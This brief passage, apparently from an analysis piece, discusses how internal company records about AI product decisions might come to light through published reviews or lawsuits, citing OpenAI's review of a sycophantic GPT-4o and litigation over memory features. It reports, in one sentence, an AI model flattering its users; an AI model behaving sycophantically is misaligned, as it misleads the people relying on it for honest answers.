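Dated internal records, such as pre-launch test results, staff objections, and the alternatives managers rejected, could settle more of this. OpenAI chose to publish a review of the sycophantic GPT-4o that revealed a little of this material. For memory, more is most likely to come out through the lawsuits, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents before trial, though a settlement could keep those documents private.
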